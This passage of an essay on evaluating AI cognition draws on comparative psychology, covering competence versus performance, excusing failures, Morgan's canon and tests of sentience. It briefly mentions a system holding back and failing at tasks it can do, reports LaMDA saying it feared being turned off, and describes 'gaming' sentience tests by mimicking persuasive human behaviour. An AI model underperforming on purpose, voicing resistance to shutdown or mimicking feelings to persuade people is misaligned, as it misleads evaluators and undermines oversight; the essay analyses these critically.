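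Firestone's example of such a failure in machines comes from judging whether two shapes are the same. Nine networks scored at or near chance. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network was still near chance after a million examples. The pictures were simple, there were only two possible answers, and even ducklings can learn similar distinctions. Firestone concluded that the difference between people and machines was deep, but mentioned in a footnote that others had found a brute-force solution with a different network design. The failure was therefore good evidence about those particular networks, which are now several generations old, but much weaker evidence about machines in general.

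### Success when a system "tries"

An evaluator also needs to know what it means for a model to have an ability. Harding and Sharadin (2024) argue in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a model can do something if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". They count a model as trying to add if adding is the best explanation of its output, without implying that it has intentions.

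One test of whether a model is adding is whether its answer changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording does. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer, but it will still output 57 if the user changes 23 to 24, so it wasn't adding.

The same test applies to the small models and the grammar question. If a model picks "1" whichever sentence comes first, swapping the sentences changes the right answer but not the model's, so in this sense the model isn't trying to judge grammar. Harding and Sharadin would not count any of its answers, right or wrong, as evidence about its knowledge of grammar.

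They also use the idea to separate two kinds of help. Worked examples may get a model to attempt the intended task, while writing out steps makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Since trying and succeeding are separate, a system that holds back, whether because of its training or for some other reason, may fail at something it can do.

Harding and Sharadin exclude prompts that contain the answer from "some set of conditions", because a model given such a prompt would be copying rather than adding. The harder problem is that the search for the right conditions never ends, since a model that fails under twenty sets might succeed under another. As a practical alternative, they suggest training the model a little further. If it soon succeeds, it probably had the ability already, and the amount of training it needed might indicate how hard the ability was to bring out. This would limit the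 search, although the extra training might itself teach the ability.

### Can any failure be excused?

Somebody determined to defend a system can always blame another demand, as Dentella's team complained in the dispute over grammar.

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, count a model as competent only if it correctly answers every version of a problem that follows the same rule, regardless of its size or wording. They gave models statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" in random order and asked about the people at the two ends of the line. A second version reworded some statements, for example as "Bob is behind Amy". With 1,024 names, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original questions correctly, but among the pairs where it gave usable answers to both versions, it got both right only 56.8% of the time.

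Too little computation explained most of a newer model's failures on the original questions with up to 1,024 names. Across those sizes, GPT-5.4 scored 77.1% without reasoning first and 99.9% with a high reasoning setting. With 2,048 names, it still scored 94% on the original version at the high setting, but only 65% on the reworded one. No answer was cut off, and the model wrote slightly more reasoning for the reworded version, so lack of room doesn't explain this failure. Jiang and Zhai also changed the presentation of these longest problems in other ways, so length may not be the only cause.

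Their standard seems too strict as a definition of competence. Someone who understands "in front of" could still make a mistake somewhere in 2,047 statements. Jiang and Zhai themselves accept that a failure on their test doesn't reveal its cause. A more reasonable policy is to allow excuses but test them. A good excuse should meet four conditions.

An explanation of a failure should predict which change will restore success. The explanation for GPT-3.5's mistakes in long sums did this very well, since adding separators to the numbers helped only when they grouped the digits from the right.

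If a failure is attributed to something other than missing understanding, there should be evidence for that explanation besides the failure itself. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) separates answers that failed because of an output limit from other failures. On mathematics problems, 49 of 450 answers from Qwen models and 5 of 300 from DeepSeek models failed because of the limit, and raising it removed all five of these DeepSeek failures. Anyone can check whether an answer was cut off. But in the Tower of Hanoi, illegal moves came far too early for the length limit to explain them.

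Evaluators should be willing to accept the same excuse for a person. The easier version also must not give the answer away, or success on it will be as weak as evidence of understanding as a pass in the bottom row of the probability table.

The excuse that small models can't handle questions about grammar does well on all four counts. If it is right, comparing probabilities should raise their scores, and it did. Word prediction provides independent support, because asking a question also got in the way there, even though the models were trained to predict words. We make the same allowance for people, since we don't conclude that a child lacks grammar because the child can't explain its rules. Comparing probabilities doesn't give away the answer, because the model still has to rank the two sentences. The excuse covers only models that pass the easier test, and only the grammar that test measures.

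Kosinski suggested that models that failed the story of the clear popcorn bag might not understand transparency. We would accept this excuse for a child, but it is less convincing here because explaining transparency should then have helped GPT-4, and it made no difference. Saying that the character recognised what was inside helped most, but that gives away most of the answer.

So the failure is evidence that this version of GPT-4 couldn't reliably work out what people know from what they can see, not that it couldn't use a character's knowledge once the story had stated it.

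### Mitchell's six principles

An excuse is a hypothesis like any other, and evaluators should treat it as sceptically as a claim of success. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell gives evaluators six principles that apply to both:

1. Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in other things.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and design controls for the alternatives.
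3. Vary the test items to see whether success is robust and carries over to new cases.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind a score.
5. Consider whether performance reflects competence.
6. Analyse the kinds of failure, and take negative results seriously.

Looking for excuses falls under the fifth principle, and the other principles guard against its misuse. The sixth is probably the most neglected. If a model gets 88% of a test right, Mitchell would look closely at the other 12%. She cites a study in which GPT-4 made more mistakes when the correct answer was unlikely text than on an equivalent task with a likelier answer. That pattern suggests an effect of training on text prediction, which a score of 88% alone would not reveal. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell argues that researchers still lack adequate methods for measuring machine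 cognition.

### Excusing people but not machines

Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models use the distinction between competence and performance almost entirely to question successes, while psychologists also use it to question people's failures. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that human participants may get attention checks as well as instructions and practice. If researchers drop the people who weren't concentrating, the human average goes up, but they don't filter out a model's careless answers in the same way.

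*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* traces part of the problem to "anthropofabulation", judging other creatures and machines against an inflated idea of human ability. Critics examine a machine's score closely but rarely examine the human standard they compare it with. Firestone adds that a small child, despite having a human brain, would almost certainly get a low behavioural score on Brain-Score, a scale of how brain-like a system is.

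Grzankowski and colleagues note that people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark readily answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Nobody concludes from this that people can't reason. Language models made what looks like a similar mistake with an old riddle, in which a boy's father dies in a crash and the surgeon says, "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models still gave that answer when the story was changed to say that the mother had died.

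The parallel is reasonable, but if it holds, a model should be able to correct its mistake when prompted, as people can. Most people see the problem with Moses once somebody tells them to check the name. If a model also corrects itself when told to reread the story, it probably matched the riddle to a familiar one too quickly. If it doesn't, the comparison with people no longer excuses its failure.

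The reverse complaint is that evaluators take people's poor scores at face value. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) describes a comparison of ChatGPT with doctors on 195 questions from a Reddit forum. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, compared with 22% of the doctors'. Collins thinks results like this often reveal more about the mediocre human answers than about the machine. Doctors replying on a public forum may write less carefully than they would for their own patients. Anyone who excuses a model's failure because it had no room to write should also consider how much time the doctors had.

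*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) argues that accurate claims about algorithms depend on rigorous comparisons with people doing the same task. A better comparison for the forum questions would use answers from doctors who were paid, had enough time and clearly understood what the raters wanted. If their ratings rose well above 22%, the original gap was partly due to how doctors write on Reddit.

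## What comparison with animals supports and where it breaks down

Researchers who doubt that people are a good yardstick for machines often compare machines with animals instead. Some take the comparison as a warning that we may be underrating machines, as we underrated animals. Others borrow experimental methods from animal research. The most ambitious use is to demand consistency, so that behaviour that counts as evidence of an ability in a crow also counts in a machine. That demand depends heavily on how alike crows and machines are, but a method can be worth borrowing even if they have nothing in common.

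### Underrated animals as a warning

Researchers have certainly underrated some animals, probably including the chimpanzees that begged from people who couldn't see them. They have overrated others, such as the horse Clever Hans. These cases don't show which mistake is more common, and the rates for animals wouldn't transfer to language models. People have an extra reason to overrate language models, because the models reply in fluent sentences and animals don't.

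Voudouris and colleagues warn against both underrating and overrating AI systems. They give trouble with long sums as an example of underrating, and image-labelling networks that can be fooled by tiny changes to an image as an example of overrating. Citing research by Ilyas and colleagues, they conclude that these networks rely mostly on superficial features such as texture.

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), the philosopher Cameron Buckner draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same research. Ilyas's team trained networks only on altered pictures of this kind, and they did well on ordinary ones. When the team removed the features that made networks easy to fool, the networks did worse on ordinary pictures. The features therefore carry real information about objects, and people may be unable to see them.

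Both readings can be right. Voudouris and colleagues are right to reject the claim that the networks recognise objects as people do, but the networks may still recognise objects in some other way. The warning is therefore a good reason to check a test for hidden demands, but not to raise one's estimate of what any particular system can do.

### Borrowed methods

Borrowing methods is much less open to objection, because a control rules out an explanation whatever the subject is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes a proposal by Alex Taylor and colleagues called signature testing. Researchers look for the errors, limits and biases that a particular way of solving the task should produce, as well as whether the subject succeeds. The way accuracy changed with distance in the ordered lists was one such signature.

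The controls need to change, though. Experimenters who work with animals guard against smells, unintended cues and past rewards. Smells don't matter when testing a language model, but its training data may include the experiment.

Animal research also has reliability problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a survey of 210 researchers in which about 90% agreed that repeating studies is important, but 79% disagreed that the field does enough of it. The typical respondent expected to publish only 80% of their studies, and some said they had left out negative or uninteresting results. AI researchers would do well to adopt the field's experimental controls, but to publish negative and uninteresting results too.

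### The demand for consistency

Western scrub jays, which belong to the crow family, hide food and come back for it later. They avoid looking for a worm if they hid it long enough ago for it to have gone off, and researchers take this as evidence that the birds remember what they hid, where and when. Now suppose that a language model reads a story about hidden food and advises against digging up the old worms. Someone who wants consistency might argue as follows:

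1. The jay's choice is evidence that it keeps track of what it hid, where and when.
2. The choice is evidence because a bird that didn't keep track would be unlikely to make it.
3. The model makes the same choice.
4. A model that didn't keep track would be just as unlikely to make it.
5. So the choice is equally good evidence about the model.

Given good controls, the claims about the jay are reasonable. The model probably does not make the same choice, since the jay relies on something it did days ago, while the model has the whole story in its input. But the argument fails mainly at the fourth step. Plenty of text mentions that worms rot, so a model could give this advice without keeping track of any dates.

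Elliott Sober (2000) argues in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds* that an observation supports a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions. For example, you can reasonably conclude from having a navel that other people have one too, but you can't conclude from owning a purple bow tie that they also own one. Similarly, the fact that people or jays use a certain ability to do something is not, by itself, a reason to think that a machine uses it.

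An invented example shows how much the background matters. Suppose a subject has a 50% chance of having the ability, and 80% of subjects with the ability pass the test, whether they are birds or machines.

| Subject | Pass with the ability | Pass without it | Chance of the ability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 80% | 5% | 94% |
| Machine that may have learned the answer from text | 80% | 40% | 67% |

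An evaluator who reaches these two conclusions is being consistent, because the same rule produced both and consistency doesn't require the same verdict. The demand for consistency still applies to somebody who dismisses a machine's success as "just statistics". That person should explain how the machine could have passed without the ability, and then test the explanation.

### Morgan's canon

Many psychologists would start by presuming that the ability is absent, following Morgan's canon. The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed this rule in 1894, and it favors explaining behavior by lower mental faculties rather than higher ones where possible. Morgan's dog opened a gate by lifting the latch with its head. It had first lifted the latch by accident and then learned to repeat the movement, though a visitor might have thought it understood latches.

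According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Morgan wanted his canon to counteract the assumption that animals are just like us. He thought this was the simplest assumption about them, and he warned that a simple explanation needn't be true. Yet people usually read the canon as a preference for simple explanations.

Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, separates two rules that are easy to confuse. Under the "razor of silence", which is easy to defend, a researcher with no evidence for a higher faculty says nothing about it. Under the "razor of denial", the researcher says the faculty is absent. Morgan meant the second rule, which needs a further argument.

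Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, trace Morgan's argument to two assumptions: an animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If the lower faculty already accounts for everything an animal does, a higher one would have brought no new advantage, so it presumably never evolved.

That reasoning is unreliable for trained networks. The network that learned clock arithmetic developed a general method even though it could already answer all its training sums from memory. Anyone who applied the canon to its training score would have concluded that it had no general method. Buckner recommends a weaker form of the canon for research on neural networks, as a reminder to test simpler explanations and stay neutral until someone has done so.

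### Anthropodenial

The primatologist Frans de Waal (1997), in *Are we in anthropodenial?*, coined "anthropodenial" for blindness to the human-like features of animals or the animal-like features of people. One of his examples is Binti Jua, a Chicago zoo gorilla who picked up a three-year-old boy after he fell into her enclosure and carried him to a door. Some scientists attributed her behaviour to a confused maternal instinct. De Waal replied that nobody looks for such explanations when a person rescues an injured dog. He argued that if two closely related species behave alike, the mental processes behind the behaviour are probably alike.

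Sober compares explanations of animal behaviour by counting the evolutionary changes each requires. Suppose people and chimpanzees share a behaviour that their distant ancestors lacked. If the same mental process produces it in both species, that process need have evolved only once, in a common ancestor, whereas different processes would require at least two changes. The shared process is therefore the simpler hypothesis, the reverse of what people usually take Morgan's canon to imply.

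The argument works only for behaviour that both species inherited from a common ancestor. If the behaviour's absence in related species suggests that it evolved twice, there are two changes whether or not the two species share a process, so simplicity no longer favours a shared one. This is why "slave-making" in ants gives us no reason to credit ants with the motives of human slave owners. Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, adds that even common inheritance only raises the probability of a shared process and may not make it high.

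Language models share no ancestor with people, so an argument that counts evolutionary changes since a common ancestor doesn't apply to them. De Waal based his case on animals being more like our relatives than like machines, so accusing an AI sceptic of anthropodenial uses his word without his argument. Models are connected to people through human writing, but that connection would make their sentences resemble ours even if the processes behind them were quite different.

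An AI system shares no ancestry with people, so its success on a test is weaker evidence of understanding than an ape's, because the same behaviour is less likely to have the same cause. Its failure is also harder to interpret, because it may not have perceived the task as the researcher intended. Apes have much the same senses as people, so a researcher can make a good guess at what an ape perceives in an experiment. With a model that receives tokens, the researcher has to investigate what information the model gets from them.

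### Buckner's inflated humans

Buckner, in *Morgan’s Canon, Meet Hume’s Dictum*, argues that sceptics measure animals against an exaggerated picture of people, an error he named anthropofabulation. His argument doesn't depend on kinship between animals and people. Daniel Povinelli, the psychologist who doubted that chimpanzees understand seeing, requires them to be able to reason about mental states across very different situations. Yet he concedes that people don't rely on this ability in most everyday dealings with one another. Comparisons also tend to favour people in practice. Children may have a parent nearby and an experimenter of their own species, while captive chimpanzees have neither.

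As a remedy, Buckner adopts the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's principle that any explanation of a mental operation people and animals share must fit both. In practice, this means researchers should be as sceptical about the human side of a comparison as about the other side.

Buckner later applied this to neural networks, although he set language aside. Critics complain that networks need far too many examples. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, trained on more than 100 million games against versions of itself, while its opponent Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner answers that we undercount human examples. People see about 10 to 12 separate images a second, so a baby who plays with a toy for ten minutes gets at least 6,000 views of it. The brain may replay these during sleep, which he thinks could bring the total to tens of thousands.

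This is a rough count, and it doesn't eliminate the gap in Go. Even if Lee's brain had replayed every game 100 times, he would have had only 5 million games. But it is sound to count both sides the same way, and Buckner doesn't claim to have proved that networks think like people.

### Which error is it?

Morgan wanted to avoid crediting animals with abilities they lack. De Waal and Buckner worry more about denying abilities that animals have. Sober argues that reducing one kind of error can't justify a rule, because the opposite rule reduces the other kind. An evaluator who failed every system would never overrate one, but wouldn't learn which systems understand. Buckner quotes Sober's remark that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism". To find out which mistake someone is making, researchers need an experiment whose result depends on whether the ability is there.

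This seems right, although gathering evidence takes time and people have to act in the meantime. A hospital that may rely on a model's understanding of drug doses should demand more evidence than a researcher choosing what to study next.

*Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* argues that comparative psychology benefits most when people with opposing biases compete. (Anthropectomy means wrongly denying human-like qualities to animals.) Something similar happened when researchers tested models with false-belief stories. One researcher claimed that models could pass, which led another to alter the stories and a third group to investigate why the alterations worked.

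### Similar abilities in different systems

These experiments would be pointless unless a computer could have cognition, and Voudouris and colleagues think one could. They think the study of animal minds already assumes what they call the "cognition thesis", that cognition can arise in systems with very different structures if their parts are arranged in the right way. Researchers have looked for cognition in bees and octopuses, and more recently in bacteria, plants and slime moulds.

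Biology offers some support for the idea that different structures can produce the same ability. Bats, birds and insects all fly with differently built wings. Cuttlefish and scrub jays both seem to remember what they ate, where and when, although their lineages separated more than 550 million years ago. If both have this kind of memory, it may have evolved twice in very different brains.

But these are all living things that had to find food. The thesis allows that a computer might have cognition without giving any reason to think that a particular computer does. It removes one objection to testing language models, but evaluators still have to show that a model without the ability would probably fail the test.

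Others think language models are too unlike animals for this kind of comparison to help. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch come close to this view in an essay carried by York University's news site, YFile (2023). They would take signs of pain seriously in a computer that copied an animal's brain neuron by neuron, but not in a language model. Their main objection is that models learn from human writing. Unfamiliar structure can't be the whole reason, since they accept signs of pain in octopuses.

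### The gaming problem

In 2022 Google engineer Blake Lemoine leaked his conversations with the language model LaMDA. Its replies included statements that it feared being turned off and that this would be exactly like death. Those words would be evidence of fear if a person said them, but LaMDA was trained on text full of people describing their fears, so it could easily have produced the same words without feeling anything.

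A system games a test of sentience, the capacity to feel, when it has no feelings but uses human data to mimic behaviour that persuades people it has them. Andrews and Birch call this the gaming problem. The system needn't intend to deceive anybody. In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, Birch points out that nobody has to worry about whether a mouse knows what people find persuasive. The problem also applies to facial expressions. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that grimaces when a trainee doctor presses too hard. The robot only converts pressure into an expression, so the grimace is no evidence of pain.

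This argument is weaker for understanding than for feeling. A robot can grimace without feeling pain, but a system that reliably answers new sums correctly can add, at least in the functional sense of understanding. Gaming is a serious problem for outward signs of understanding, such as a fluent explanation or a textbook answer, but a much smaller one for success on new problems that the system couldn't have copied. So the view that models are too unlike animals to compare goes too far, although it is convincing for models' reports of their own feelings.

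Training on human text mainly weakens inferences from a model's successes, but it can also weaken inferences from its failures. A base model continues text as people would, and people write many wrong answers. A mistake may therefore reflect what usually follows such a question in human text rather than what the model can work out.

### Tests that the subject has read

Unlike animals, models may also have been trained on the tests, the answers, and discussions of what a good answer would prove. Andrews and Birch predicted that their own essay would soon be in some model's training data.

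Success on a published test is weaker evidence of understanding because the system may have seen the test in training. Failure on the original version is, if anything, more informative, since the system failed despite that possible help. Failure on an altered version is harder to interpret. When models gave the usual answer to a changed riddle about a surgeon, their memory of the old riddle may have misled them. An evaluator can check this by setting the same problem in a story that doesn't resemble the riddle.

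### Which system is the subject?

When a crow solves a problem, it is clear which animal solved it. With AI, Meertens and colleagues ask whether an evaluator should test a single component or the whole group, such as one firefighting drone or its swarm. Testing drones one at a time may miss what they can do together. Biologists face a similar question about ants, since some treat a colony as a single "superorganism".

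The small language model that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi did so in a setup that included the researchers' prompts and a vote on each move, so the success can't be credited to the model alone. Nor is one model's failure evidence about what the whole setup can do. Both kinds of inference are weaker until the evaluator specifies exactly what is being tested, including any instructions, notes and tools.

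### Where models are better subjects

In one way, a language model is a far better subject than a crow, because researchers can repeat a test on it exactly. When an animal experiment fails to replicate, the original team can often blame differences in the setting or the animals. That excuse is much weaker when both tests used the same model and prompt.

Repeating a test exactly makes it easier to rule out luck as the explanation for a success or a failure. It doesn't correct a bad test, which will give the same misleading result every time. A thousand runs of one model are also still trials with a single subject, so the results may not hold for a model with different training.

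With access to a model's internals, researchers can also look for the method behind a success, as they did with clock arithmetic. After a failure, they can check whether the model had the information but didn't use it, as happened when a half-trained model couldn't yet choose the right verb. Researchers can't examine a dog this thoroughly. But these checks take a lot of work in large models, and outsiders can't do them if a company keeps the model closed.

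### Understanding and consciousness

None of this evidence shows that a system is conscious. The philosopher Ned Block distinguished access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning and action, from phenomenal consciousness, which is what it feels like to be in a mental state. Tests of functional understanding show at most that a system can use information well. Meertens and colleagues prefer to call that capacity "awareness" in machines, partly so that evaluators can measure it without taking a position on whether the machine feels anything.

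A good score would count as evidence of consciousness only if using information in that way required feeling, and theories of consciousness disagree about what consciousness requires. Andrews and Birch add that researchers built these theories around people. Even if researchers agreed on how conscious processing works in people, they might not be able to tell which of its features are essential and which just happen to be human.

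Mimicry makes it even harder to infer consciousness from behaviour. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober would assume that aliens with sophisticated behaviour are conscious, since it would be strange if only humans were lucky enough to be conscious. They do not extend that assumption to systems designed to mimic the superficial signs of consciousness.

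Examining a model's internal activity doesn't yet settle whether it is sentient either. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers about sentience with the output of classifiers trained on their internal activity. On 51 general questions, Qwen3-32B gave "yes" an average probability of 0.97 when the question was about humans and 0.12 when it was about the model itself. The classifier's figures were 0.98 and 0.07, so it found no sign that the model internally represented the answer as "yes" while denying sentience. But a model could have learned from human writing to represent AI systems as not sentient, which would produce the same figures whether or not it felt anything.
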